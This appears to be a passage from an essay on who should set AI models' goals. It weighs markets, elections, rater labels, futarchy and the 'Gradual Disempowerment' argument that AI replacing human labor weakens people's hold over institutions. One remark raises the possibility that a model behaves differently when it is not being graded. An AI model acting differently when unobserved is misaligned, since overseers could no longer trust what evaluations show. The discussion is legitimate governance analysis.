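Pennington replies that people can often provide shared goods by contract, for example by joining a private residential community with rules about smoke. A resident who dislikes the rules can move to another community. But everyone shares the same atmosphere and cannot leave it, and Pennington accepts that there is a strong case for a central authority to impose a worldwide carbon tax.

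Knight and Johnson's argument about second-order tasks relies on elections producing losers, who have the standing and the motive to demand that a decision be reconsidered. It doesn't require elections to be efficient. A customer who dislikes an arrangement can leave without persuading anyone. Pennington objects that a majority can try only one set of rules at a time, whereas families choosing child care can compare how relatives, paid nurseries and communes work out. This is a good reason to leave child care to families, but a legislature can decide to do that. Knight and Johnson's argument matters more when people can't agree on whether an experiment is harming outsiders.

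Vermeule (*Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy*, 2013) worries that a democracy with this much authority might vote to abolish itself, or that the public might take over decisions better left to experts. Knight and Johnson reply to the first worry that the losers would resist abolition. In reply to the second, they cite the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who got American health agencies to change how they tested drugs but didn't try to run the research. The activists relied more on protest than on ballots, so the example supports public pressure more clearly than elections.

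A majority vote can't justify majority rule, since people must first accept that a majority should decide. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, propose unanimous agreement as the test for such basic rules. A person may agree in advance to majority rule, knowing that she will sometimes lose, because getting everyone's consent to each decision would take too much time and effort. But in practice, requiring unanimity lets anyone who benefits from the existing rules block a change.

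The political scientist Charles Lindblom challenges the claim that governments can rewrite the rules of markets. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argues that governments need firms to invest and hire but usually can't order them to, so officials offer them favorable terms. The book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books agrees that business is therefore not just one interest group among equals. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees the same pattern in Tesla's relationship with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where it opened a factory.

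Business limits what elections can do, as Lindblom argued, but elections can still bring real change. California's voters banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. Disclosure is a modest demand, though, and a law that set the objectives for companies' models would probably meet more resistance.

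### Labels

Raters can do some things that shoppers and voters can't, which suggests a case for labels:

1. Raters judge an AI model's behavior directly, while a purchase or ballot affects behavior only through a manager or an official.
2. A developer can choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how much each answer counts, so it can correct faults that are hard to fix in prices and votes.
3. Developers will use this freedom in people's interests.
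4. So labels should set the goals of AI models.

Raters observe behavior directly, but they see only a sample of it, usually before its consequences occur. Developers can ask them again once the results are known, as in the shopping experiment with hindsight ratings. This improves the judgments but doesn't show whether a model would behave the same way if nothing indicated that it was being graded.

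Developers have the advantage of being free to design the rating process. A developer that finds it has no blind raters can hire some next week, while changing election law may take years. But Edelman and colleagues point out that a developer has to choose a few comparisons from an infinite number. To learn whether people value integrity, it has to ask about cases where honesty conflicts with kindness or a promise becomes hard to keep. It can pick those cases only if it already has an idea of what integrity is, so its own view of what matters affects the results before anyone rates an answer.

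Raters can't add questions to the developer's list. Somebody also decides what goes on a ballot or a shop's shelves, but a new party can run for office and a new bakery can open.

Nobody gave developers a mandate to decide how much each rater's preference counts. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer blunt answers and 30 prefer gentle ones. If the developer counts each rater in the minority 2.5 times, gentle answers win 75 to 70. The developer can do this without telling users.

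Customers who keep using a chatbot give some evidence that they consent to its developer's choices, but people who don't use it can't withdraw consent by leaving. Regulators also make decisions that nobody voted on, but a legislature gave them that job and can take it away. If a legislature gave developers their mandate in the same way, their authority to rely on rater labels would depend on votes.

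### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy*, proposes dividing the work between elections and markets:

1. Democracies often adopt harmful policies because they ignore people who know better.
2. Betting markets are good at collecting what people know, because those who bet badly lose money.
3. It is fairly easy to tell afterward whether a nation is rich and satisfied or poor and miserable.
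4. So elected representatives should define and measure national welfare, and betting markets should identify the policies that will raise it.

Suppose a legislature has defined a welfare index, and someone proposes a levee program. Traders in two markets bet on what the index will be in ten years. Bets in one market count only if the program goes ahead, and bets in the other only if it doesn't. If the prices clearly imply an index of 72 with the levees and 70 without, the program becomes law. Voters in the disaster study described earlier didn't reward spending on preparedness, but a trader who understood levees could make money by betting on their benefits.

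Hanson notes that orange juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts and that betting markets beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. These examples are encouraging, but printer sales are much easier to measure than national welfare. Hanson suggests that the index of national welfare could include health, leisure, inequality and the environment as well as income. Anything the legislature left out of the index would have no effect on which policies were chosen through the markets.

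Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that futarchy's market prices show correlation rather than causation. If a government tends to build levees when it has secret warnings of floods, traders will expect bad years after it builds them, even if levees help.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this. Suppose coin A has a 60 percent chance of heads. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders may pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind it is before the market closes. They win if B always lands heads, and otherwise they get their money back because the organizers flip A instead.

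Hanson agrees in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices can mislead in this way, but only if information arrives after traders set a price and before the decision. He suggests that a government could announce when it will decide, let insiders trade, and include waiting as an option. When someone ran the coin market with real traders, the traders at first priced B far above A, but the prices were right by the close. Hanson's remedies seem workable for scheduled decisions but would be harder to use in an emergency, and letting officials bet on their own decisions could invite corruption.

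Labels allow a similar division, in which the public could set the rules for AI models and raters could judge whether particular answers follow them. Anthropic's experiment with about 1,000 Americans worked roughly like this, except that an AI model applied the rules. Edelman and colleagues object that the public's principles included statements such as "The AI should be fun", which nobody can apply consistently. A rater who has to decide what counts as fun is partly writing the rule.

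Edelman and colleagues expect clearer results from Moral Graph Elicitation, the interview method described earlier. Even with clearer rules, labels would have a mandate only if developers had to follow those rules. A law could require that, but voters would then hold the final authority through elections.

### The need for human labor

These arguments assume that firms and governments will keep responding to purchases and votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this depends on something else:

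1. Voting and consumer choice are the explicit ways in which people keep institutions serving them.
2. Institutions also serve people because they need human labor and thought, an implicit influence that may matter more.
3. AI could take over most of that work.
4. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and purchases and votes would lose force too.

Pay for work makes up about 60 percent of the American economy and supplies much of the money people spend. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to *rentier states*, which get their income from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore their citizens.

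The evidence on whether oil hinders democracy is mixed. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that growing resource wealth didn't generally make countries less democratic over the long run, but in 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross found that oil had hindered democracy since the 1970s. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Even oil states still need teachers, police and soldiers, so they don't show what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

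A government could replace lost wages with a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend for money on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

If the need for human labor fades, prices will increasingly reflect the wants of people who own capital or receive public payments. Elections will matter more, because they can decide who gets those payments, but governments will have less to lose by ignoring the results. Rater labels depend less on wages, but developers can replace raters with AI models. People would therefore have good reason to secure legal rights to income, votes and a say in AI training while firms and governments still need their work.
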